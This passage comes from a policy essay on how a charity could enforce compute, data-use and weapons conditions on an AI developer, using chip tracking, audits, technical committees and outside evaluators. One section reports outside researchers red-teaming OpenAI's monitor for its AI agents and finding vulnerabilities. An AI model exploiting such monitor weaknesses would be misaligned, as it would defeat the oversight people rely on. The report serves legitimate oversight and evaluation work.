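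Confidential computing encrypts data while a chip processes it and lets the chip sign a statement of what software it is running. It could therefore support claims about a training run, but Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that it did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks on chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have disagreed in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's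 Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

As of early December 2026, the act is not yet law but is likely to pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that Newsroom America described in November would have accepted inspections or company statements instead of timed signals. Company statements are much weaker evidence, as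 the smuggling cases suggest.

Even the strictest version would locate chips but not disable them. Foster told reporters that he would propose a further bill in 2027 requiring advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to check it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would be close to the licensing scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, with the government issuing the licences. None of these bills would cap the size of a training run in the United States.

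### Tests of whether a dataset trained a model

The condition on patient records requires a different kind of evidence. The developer is allowed to train medical models on the records, so the charity would have to show that the developer also used them for something else, such as a model that sets insurance prices.

The usual statistical test, membership inference, relies on a model's tendency to predict text from its training data a little better than similar text it wasn't trained on. A hospital could therefore run the insurance model on 10,000 records it had shared and 10,000 it had kept. If the test flagged 500 of the shared records (5%) as likely training data and 100 of the others (1%), the gap would be far too large to be a coincidence.

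The gap could still have an innocent cause. The shared records might be older, or from a department whose doctors use standard phrases that are common on the internet. To rule this out, the hospital would need an identical model trained without the records, which does not exist. Without one, nobody knows how often the test gives a false alarm. This is a serious weakness in American federal courts, where judges consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. The tests also work poorly on large language models, which may be trained on each record only once among trillions of words. In many experiments on these models, the tests have done little better than guessing.

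To get better evidence, the hospital could invent records for 1,000 similar patients before sharing the data, include one chosen at random, and keep the other 999 secret. If the insurance model had not trained on the hospital's records, the included patient would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first in a test for signs of training. A court could understand that error rate, and the hospital could repeat the process with several more invented patients.

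The hospital must be able to see the probability that the model gives to each word, and many companies hide these probabilities. The developer might also remove odd records when it cleans the data, so a negative result would not prove that the developer had kept its promise.

A model that reproduces long passages word for word gives much stronger evidence that it trained on them. *The New York Times* relied on such passages when it sued OpenAI in 2023. But a model can train on a hospital's records without being able to recite them, and reciting them could reveal private patient information.

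### Inspecting training records

Courts can also order a developer to open its files. In the *Times* case, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers said that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspaper had requested and denied that any files were lost. An agreement made in advance could avoid such disputes by having the experts work on a copy held by a neutral party.

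Experts can search only the data the developer shows them. To check that the list of training data is complete, a verifier could repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and record the data used in each interval. The verifier would choose some intervals at random, train from the copy saved at the start of each one with the recorded data, and check whether the result matched the copy saved at the end.

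If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly used patient records in 10 of them, a verifier who repeated 100 intervals would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one. This would take a tenth of the original computing. The results would not match perfectly, because large clusters add numbers in slightly different orders each time, and the developer could try to hide a small amount of forbidden data within those differences. The method is therefore better at ruling out heavy use of the records than at ruling out any use.

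### Proof of deletion

When the 25 years end, or if the developer breaks the condition, the hospitals will want the records deleted. No test can prove that nobody has kept a copy. A company can sign a certificate of destruction, and an auditor can check known servers and backups, but neither can rule out a copy on an engineer's laptop.

To reduce this problem, the hospitals could supply the records only encrypted and release the key only to chips that run approved training software under confidential computing. When the hospitals destroy the key, every encrypted copy becomes useless. This protects the records only if no readable copy ever left the chips, so the hospitals need to set it up before they share any data. Destroying the key also does not affect models already trained on the records.

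### Logs and attestation on hosted models

For the weapons condition, the evidence depends on where the model runs. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, every request passes through its systems. Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of hosted models. The ratings draw on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 had a commercial technical basis in production. They include:

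- counting the tokens in each request
- linking requests to an identified account
- recording the region that served a request
- blocking outputs that break a policy
- suspending a customer

Ansari rates a mechanism as ready if a major provider has the basic technology in production, which does not mean that an outside verifier could rely on it. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

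The records also do not last long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content left out. Google's standard period is 90 days. A charity that heard a rumour of weapons work a year after it happened might find no records to inspect. The foundation's contract should therefore require the developer to keep at least the account names, dates and volumes for several years, and the content for longer than a month when a reviewer has flagged it.

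Logs from the developer are a weak check because the developer is the party that the condition restricts. Attestation is meant to help by running the model inside protected hardware that signs a statement of which software it loaded. An outsider can then check that the answers came from the approved model with its safeguards in place. Ansari estimates that this is two or three years away for hosted models. The hardware exists, but none of the four companies offers such proof through its ordinary service. A purely mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer is further off, because for large models it would take far more computing than is commercially practical.

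Ansari also tested the mechanisms against different kinds of cheater. The favourable ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not very sophisticated. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a company with the resources of a state. The foundation's developer falls between these two cases. It probably couldn't forge a hardware signature, but it could easily run a second copy of the model secretly.

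Even complete logs may not show a user's purpose. Someone who asks how to keep a small rocket stable in flight may be a student, a hobbyist or a missile designer. The charity can often learn more from who holds the account than from the question. If the customer is a defence contractor, the charity has a reason to look further.

A downloaded model leaves no such records, because it runs on the user's own computer without an account or any contact with the developer. Ansari treats these copies as a gap in coverage. An outsider would have to learn of weapons use from other sources, such as a whistle-blower, a procurement document or the weapon itself. If the foundation is serious about this condition, it should not let the developer publish the weights.

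### Privacy and constitutional objections

Checks that help a verifier can also expose customers' private information. A drug company that rents some of the 20,000 chips will not want a charity to read its research, and a government that can inspect every training run could use the same powers against journalists or political opponents. O'Gara and colleagues accept that poorly designed hardware checks could increase government surveillance.

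The law limits monitoring most strictly when the government does it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines whether the United States could make cloud providers report on their customers. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not searches by private companies acting for their own reasons. Courts have mostly allowed internet companies to scan for images of child abuse and report what they find, because the companies chose to scan and the law requires only the report.

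But if a law made a cloud provider search its customers' training data, a court could decide that the provider was acting as the government's agent, because providers don't appear to do this now and they promise not to. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, in part because encryption resembles translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Courts have not settled the question for cloud data.

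Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would violate the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. This argument depends on treating computer code as speech.

Lu proposes limiting reports to objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. Customers have a weaker claim to privacy in these figures because they already share them with the provider. Like AWS's billing records, the figures would help enforce a cap on training compute but would do little to enforce limits on data and model use.

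The government may also lack the statutory authority to regulate rented computing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on "remote access" to advanced chips (BIS 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work count together, which makes it harder to split a job between sites, and suppliers must keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers.

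The rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once but does not cap its total use over time. A customer with 750 H100s could stay below the threshold and still reach 10^26 operations after a little over four years at peak speed.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also asked Congress for authority over such services. A cloud company could use both facts to challenge the rule. The government can answer that it is regulating what happens to American chips after export, as it has long done. Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department that authority, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

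Location checks raise fewer privacy problems, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a compulsory location feature would give attackers a new way into the chips. The risk deserves testing, but a timed reply needs to contain only a signature and the chip's identity, not information about the customer's work. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. The security objection is much stronger against offline licensing, because anyone who stole the issuer's key or pressured the issuer could decide whose chips kept running.

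The foundation avoids most of the constitutional problems because it is a private body and the developer agrees to the checks. It still has to protect the developer's customers, who did not negotiate the conditions. Each rental agreement should state which figures the developer will report, and allow inspection of content only if those figures or a credible complaint give reason to suspect a breach. A customer who objects can then rent chips elsewhere before putting any data on the cluster.

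## When the enforcer cannot check compliance itself

The patients' charity knows a lot about hospitals but probably employs nobody who has run a GPU cluster. It could have a clear right to enforce the 10^26 limit and still be unable to tell whether the developer's answers to its questions were true. The developer would know this, which weakens the restriction from the start.

### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

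Suppose a breach would earn the developer a gain G, the enforcer would detect it with probability p, and a detected breach would cost the developer a penalty F. A developer that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × F > G

If a forbidden training run would bring in an extra $200 million and the charity would detect half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed $400 million to deter it. If the charity would detect only one in twenty, the penalty must exceed $4 billion, which may be more than the developer is worth. A company can't lose more than it has, so past that point a heavier penalty adds no deterrence and the charity has to improve its chances of detection.

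Good detection does not help if the penalty is too small. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so even if detection were certain, the law would not deter this breach unless the state could count more than 200 violations. Delay also weakens a penalty. To a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, $4 billion due in five years is worth about $2.5 billion today, and the managers who chose the breach may have left by then. But the formula leaves out conscience, reputation and employees who talk to journalists, all of which help the enforcer.

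Checking a sample of the developer's work raises p, but by how much depends on the number of forbidden runs. An auditor who checks a random 10% of training runs will catch a single forbidden run 10% of the time. If there are ten forbidden runs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Ten breaches worth $20 million each would therefore require a penalty of about $310 million, assuming the developer pays it only once however many breaches are caught, while one breach worth $200 million would require $2 billion.

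Random checks would suit the weapons condition, since a military customer would probably use a model thousands of times. They would work poorly for the compute limit, because the developer may want only one very large model, which they could miss. The foundation's cluster needs at least 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, even in the faster 8-bit format, so the auditor could instead check every run that lasts four weeks or more. The developer could still split a long run into short ones, so the auditor would also have to ask where each run's starting weights came from.

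All this assumes that the person checking can recognise a breach. An enforcer without that skill or access to the facts tends to rely on substitutes for direct checking.

### Facebook and the deletion certificates

One substitute for checking compliance is a signed promise. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app. Roughly 300,000 people installed it, but it also gathered information about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

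Facebook learned of this from a Guardian article in December 2015. It removed the app and told those who held the data to delete it and certify that they had. Kogan signed a certification in 2016, and Cambridge Analytica sent a formal certificate in April 2017. In March 2018 the New York Times and the Observer reported that copies still existed. Facebook sent auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office only after these reports. Britain's data protection regulator, which was about to search the building itself, asked them to stop.

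In 2015, Facebook had plenty of engineers who could have examined a server, but it lacked a strong reason to look. A thorough search might have produced a scandal, while a certificate let it treat the matter as closed. A charity could also come to rely on certificates, though for a more innocent reason, because a signed letter is the only form of evidence it can read without help.

Certificates still have some use because a false one can turn a breach of contract into fraud, which raises F. But certificates do not raise p unless someone checks them.

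### An assessor that the company hired

Facebook was already under supervision at the time. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement over claims that the company had misled users about privacy. The settlement required Facebook to have an independent professional assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

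PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned about Cambridge Analytica and collected the certificates. PwC tested controls that Facebook had largely defined itself, so it could find them effective while a political consultancy held Facebook's data.

In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty for breaches of the 2012 order, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook's share price had risen the day the figure leaked, presumably because investors had feared worse. Under the new order, the assessor must gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers assert. Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC can approve or remove it. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tighter restrictions, citing gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found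 in the privacy programme.

In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a field experiment that gives better evidence on how to hire auditors. Factories in Gujarat, India, chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment can't show how much each change mattered because it made them all at once. But the foundation could copy the whole package cheaply by putting the auditor's fees in a fund that the charity controls and paying a second expert to repeat part of each audit.

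### Twelve officers abroad

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has legal powers that the charity could never get and employs people who understand chips, but too few of them. Axios (2025) reported that in June 2025 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress for money to increase the number of its export control officers abroad from 12 to 30. These officers check what foreign companies do with American goods of every kind, not just AI chips.

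Tavenner gave a figure of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 37,500 for each of the 12 officers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put smuggling in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Estimates this far apart suggest that nobody, including the bureau, has a reliable count.

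GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that staff turnover has since reached nearly 20% and that the number of licences processed has fallen by about 25%.

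In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also wrote that the bureau had added no company to its blacklist of foreign firms for more than nine months, after adding 465 entries in 2023. Warren is a political opponent of the people who run the bureau, but most of these figures are easy to check against its published notices and annual reports. An outdated blacklist is a serious weakness because smugglers can set up a new shell company in days.

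The bureau wants to expand again and has asked for 290 more enforcement agents, 40 more officers abroad and 38 engineers for fiscal 2027, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Congress would have to fund these positions and the bureau would have to fill them. The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access adds rented computing to what the same staff must monitor. Location checks built into chips would reduce the work, but someone would still have to investigate the alarms.

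The charity would be in a worse position because it would have no inspectors. A right to audit the developer would be of little use without a budget for an auditor, and the developer's lawyers may well agree to it for that reason.

### Committees of engineers

American courts have twice dealt with this problem in antitrust cases by setting up a committee of engineers inside the restricted party. In 2002 a federal court approved a settlement that required Microsoft to give rivals the technical information their software needed to work with Windows. The government lawyers responsible for enforcing it could not judge whether thousands of pages of documentation were accurate.

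The settlement created a technical committee of three experts. Microsoft chose one, the government side chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff and gave them offices on its campus. They could read source code, demand documents and interview employees. The committee's engineers tested Microsoft's documentation by trying to build working software from it, and reported the errors to Microsoft. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of it. The main restrictions were due to expire in 2007, but the court extended parts of the judgment until May 2011, largely because the documentation was taking so long.

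Lawyers alone could hardly have found those errors. The government could not, however, use the committee's findings as evidence in court or call its members to testify. This restriction made Microsoft more willing to open its files, but if Microsoft had refused to fix something, the government would have had to prove the breach from other sources.

The court that found Google had illegally monopolised online search adopted a similar arrangement in its December 2025 judgment. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and a five-member technical committee helps the government set the terms and monitor Google. The Justice Department, a group of states and Google each recommended one of the first three members, according to PYMNTS. Those three then chose Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves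 final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

Google pays for the committee, but the government side approves its annual budget and staff. The committee can demand documents, and members can see source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules. According to the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the three original members could not start until they had signed agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity, which took until March 30, 115 days after the judgment. In that time, the foundation's cluster could have performed almost 10^26 operations at 50% utilisation.

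By early May, Google and the government had still not agreed on the terms for reading source code. Google had not named an employee to answer the committee's questions about data security, more than a month after the government first passed them on. But when it received a formal demand for documents about its search contracts, it delivered a first batch in four days. The foundation should therefore have every confidentiality and access agreement signed before it pays for the chips, and give the auditor a right to demand specific records by a deadline.

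Google has legitimate complaints as well. A company that pays for a committee and opens its source code to it will want to know how the committee spends the money and who reads the code. May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that the judge agreed in June 2026 that Google deserved more information about the committee. Google had earlier argued for part-time members with pay closer to that of expert witnesses. Part-time members would cost less, but they would find it harder to keep up with a company of Google's size.

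Committee members may also favour a future employer. The judgment bars members and staff from working for Google or its competitors while they serve and for a year afterwards, unless the court approves. In the Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2026), the two sides proposed naming 11 of these competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. A longer list will deter more experts from taking the job, since these are the companies most likely to hire them.

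Rivals can try to influence a committee too. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a blueprint for the Google committee, and its contributors include an employee of DuckDuckGo, a search company that stands to gain if Google has to share more. The advice may still be good, but the foundation would face the same conflict of interest if it invited a competing AI company to suggest auditors for its developer.

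### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to admit outside experts without a court order. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had admitted staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

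Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, is on that level for now.

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator needs expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. But Anthropic decides who meets those criteria. Experts told Reuters that this choice threatens independence, and the same applies to OpenAI. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on.

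Outside experts can find a lot in a short time. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems. METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An auditor with a right to return could check whether such fixes worked.

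### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its most ambitious review so far on November 5, 2026. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build better models might soon move too fast for any safeguard. The review was separate from the embedding arrangement and began before it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, drawing on about 15 interviews and extensive internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing.

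METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The published evidence for this estimate is largely an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had been improving on that index at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

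METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could reveal only that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on that information. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of what might slow Anthropic down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but thinks Congress should demand the full version of about 100 pages.

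Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from an enforcer with a duty of confidentiality. Evaluators can leak, however, and attackers do target them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either.

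Even with the redactions, METR gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

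METR depends on Anthropic in several ways. It takes no fee, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. These ties do not seem to have stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave it access that summer. Donors fund METR's work and committed around $71 million in six months of 2026, which makes it easier for METR to risk losing one company's goodwill.

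METR has no right to insist on a check. It had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The same kind of measurement would have settled whether OpenAI kept its promise of 20% of its computing for the Superalignment team. METR was working by invitation, so it could report that the check had been dropped but could not reinstate it. The foundation's auditor would avoid this problem if the contract listed the checks and made refusing one a breach.

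The charity's auditor would also have an easier question to answer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI safety because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). That is a serious objection to a promise such as "we will train only safe models", but it has much less force against the 10^26 limit. An auditor could report whether a developer had kept to that limit without revealing how it trained anything. A clear term therefore eases the conflict over trade secrets, since the charity may never need to see the evidence that a developer would want to redact.

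Cost is a bigger worry over 25 years. If a team of six cost $3 million a year, it would cost $75 million over the term, before inflation, compared with about $500 million for the cluster at $25,000 a chip. The foundation would not need six people all year for one cluster, but it should set aside the auditor's money at the start, since a later board may prefer to spend it on something more popular.

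### Making the developer prove compliance

The charity can reduce its need for expertise by making the developer show that it is complying. Normally the party that alleges a breach must prove it, but the contract could require the developer to deliver certain evidence every quarter and treat a missing or incomplete delivery as a breach. The charity then only has to notice that a document is missing.

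American customs officers use this approach for goods from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where many companies are accused of using forced labour. They can't inspect factories there, so under a 2021 law they presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. They have stopped thousands of shipments on this basis. The law surely blocks some innocent goods too, because an honest importer may be unable to trace its cotton to a particular field.

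The foundation's developer could have similar trouble, because it can prove how it used its own chips but can't easily prove that it never rented others. The contract should list what counts as enough evidence, such as a record of every long run, electricity bills, and a list, signed by the chief executive, of all cloud accounts. Signed records generated by the chips could replace some of this evidence once they can cover whole training runs.

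The penalty for failing to deliver the evidence has to be nearly as heavy as the penalty for the breach. If breaking the 10^26 limit costs $400 million and withholding the records costs $1 million, a developer that has broken the limit will withhold the records.

Someone still has to read the developer's reports critically. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case, a document meant to show that an aircraft is safe to fly. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who should have challenged it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because of its long record. A charity that receives a 200-page report each quarter from a developer it likes could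 easily assume compliance in the same way, so the auditor should test a few claims from each report.

Requiring the developer to deliver evidence of compliance by a deadline puts most of the cost on the developer, which already has the records. It also lowers the risk of capture, because a missed deadline triggers the consequence even if the charity's staff are on good terms with the developer. A developer that genuinely fears leaks of its trade secrets might withhold a document and breach the contract, so the contract should allow it to deliver sensitive evidence to the auditor alone.

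### Terms that a layman can check

Some of the foundation's conditions could use simpler measures. The charity can't count operations, but it can understand a limit on chip-days, the number of chips used on one model multiplied by the number of days they run. One H100 running at peak speed for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations in the 16-bit format and twice that in the 8-bit format. A limit of 500,000 chip-days would therefore keep any model on these chips below 10^26 operations, whatever the format or utilisation. An accountant could check it against the cluster's job records, much as they would check time sheets.

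The simpler limit is far stricter than the original. The developer would reach it after using the whole cluster for 25 days. At a realistic 35% utilisation in the 16-bit format, the developer would by then have done only about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, 15% of what the foundation meant to allow, and would reasonably object.

The two sides could set a default limit of 500,000 chip-days and let the developer exceed it by proving that the run is still under 10^26 operations. Below the limit, the developer would hand over only job records, and the charity would need no engineer. Above it, the developer would have to pay for an auditor, chosen by the charity, to measure the actual operations before the run continued. The developer could decide whether a bigger model was worth the cost and intrusion of an audit.

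Keeping the patient records on the hospitals' own servers, which would protect them in a bankruptcy, would also make the second condition easier to check, because hospital staff could watch what goes out. The staff would still have to ask what each model trained there is for. For weapons, the contract could bar sales to defence ministries and to any company on the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual list of the 100 largest arms producers, which anyone can compare with a customer list.

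Simple terms can fail to serve their purpose, as with the profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted for AGI. A ban based on a list of arms makers would stop a defence ministry's hospital from using the medical model, but a start-up that designs drones and is too small to be listed could buy access. The foundation should keep its general ban on weapons use alongside the list, and let the charity approve exceptions for customers such as the military hospital.

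## What an enforcer can obtain after a breach

Suppose that in year 6 the charity's auditor reports that the developer has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The table compares the main remedies the charity could seek for this kind of breach.

| Remedy | Does it stop the harm? | How fast? | Can a court tell whether the developer obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | No | Years | Yes |
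| Injunction (a court order to stop) | Yes, if the run is still going | Days to months | Only with job records |
| Loss of cloud access | Yes, until the developer finds other chips | Hours | Yes, from billing records |
| Return of the gift | Partly | Years, if the developer contests it | Yes |
| Removal of directors | Only if their successors act differently | Years in court, days through a special share | Yes |
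| Deletion of the model | Yes, unless copies remain | Months | Hardly |

### Money

Damages for breach of contract normally cover only what the injured party lost. The charity has no loss to show, because the 10^26 limit protects the public from a risk and a model that exceeds the limit may never hurt anyone. A court might therefore award the charity only nominal damages, such as one dollar.

Courts occasionally make the wrongdoer give up its gain. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska, which had used more river water than its agreement with Kansas allowed, to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and a further $1.8 million out of its own gains. The foundation would like a similar award, but judges decide case by case whether to grant one, and Kansas waited more than eight years after the overuse for its award.

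The parties can also fix the damages in advance, which helps when nobody can calculate the loss. In 1914 the House of Lords let Dunlop collect £5 for every tyre a dealer had sold below list price. But courts refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty, and they are suspicious when a contract sets the same sum for trivial and serious breaches. American courts generally expect the sum to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, so a $400 million clause in favour of a charity that lost almost nothing would be easy to challenge.

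English courts have become more generous to enforcers. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed by 56 minutes in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for other drivers.

### Orders to stop

To get an injunction, the charity would have to show that money could not repair the harm. Its lack of a provable loss helps, but judges are still cautious about granting injunctions before a trial. When Elon Musk asked for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's restructuring, the judge called the request "extraordinary and rarely granted", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The contract can state that a breach would cause irreparable harm, which Delaware courts often accept but many other courts treat as only one piece of evidence.

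What an enforcer can obtain depends more on timing than on wording. At 35% utilisation, the foundation's cluster takes 165 days to reach the limit, so a judge could stop the training run in the second month, but after it ended could only forbid the developer to use the model.

A cloud provider can suspend an account much faster, but the customer may move to another provider, as the Israeli unit reportedly planned to do after Microsoft's suspension. Cutting off a cluster also does little to stop the use of a finished model, because running a model for a few customers takes far fewer chips than training it.

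### Return of the gift and removal of directors

A gift agreement can require the property to go back to the donor, or on to another charity, if the recipient breaks a condition. In 1933 the United Daughters of the Confederacy gave $50,000 towards a dormitory at a Tennessee college that later merged with Vanderbilt University. When Vanderbilt wanted to remove "Confederate" from the building's name, a state appeals court ruled in 2005 that it must either keep the name or return the gift at its present value. Vanderbilt paid $1.2 million in 2016 and removed the word.

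The case shows that a donor can win this remedy, but that a rich enough recipient can pay to escape the condition. The remedy is weaker for chips because they lose value, while a building may gain it. The foundation should therefore ask for money as well as the hardware. Naming another charity to receive them would give a second organisation a reason to watch the developer.

Courts rarely remove directors quickly. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association and its leader, Wayne LaPierre, in 2020 over misuse of the group's money. A jury found against LaPierre in February 2024, weeks after he resigned, and that July a judge barred him from paid positions there for ten years. When Musk asked a court to remove OpenAI's two top executives, the judge seemed reluctant to undo an arrangement that public officials had negotiated, according to Engadget. A trust with a special share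 can replace the directors it elects without asking a judge, though the new directors would still have to stop the forbidden work themselves.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator may order a company to destroy a model that it trained on improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making wrongdoers give up their profits. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the Federal Trade Commission's first use of it to 2019, when the agency ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived wholly or partly from the Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica had already closed, so the order had little effect on it, but the next three orders in the table applied to companies that were still operating.

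| | Everalbum (2021) | WW/Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to delete | Any that used app users' biometric data | Any that used children's data from the app | Any derived from customers' images in its face-recognition system |
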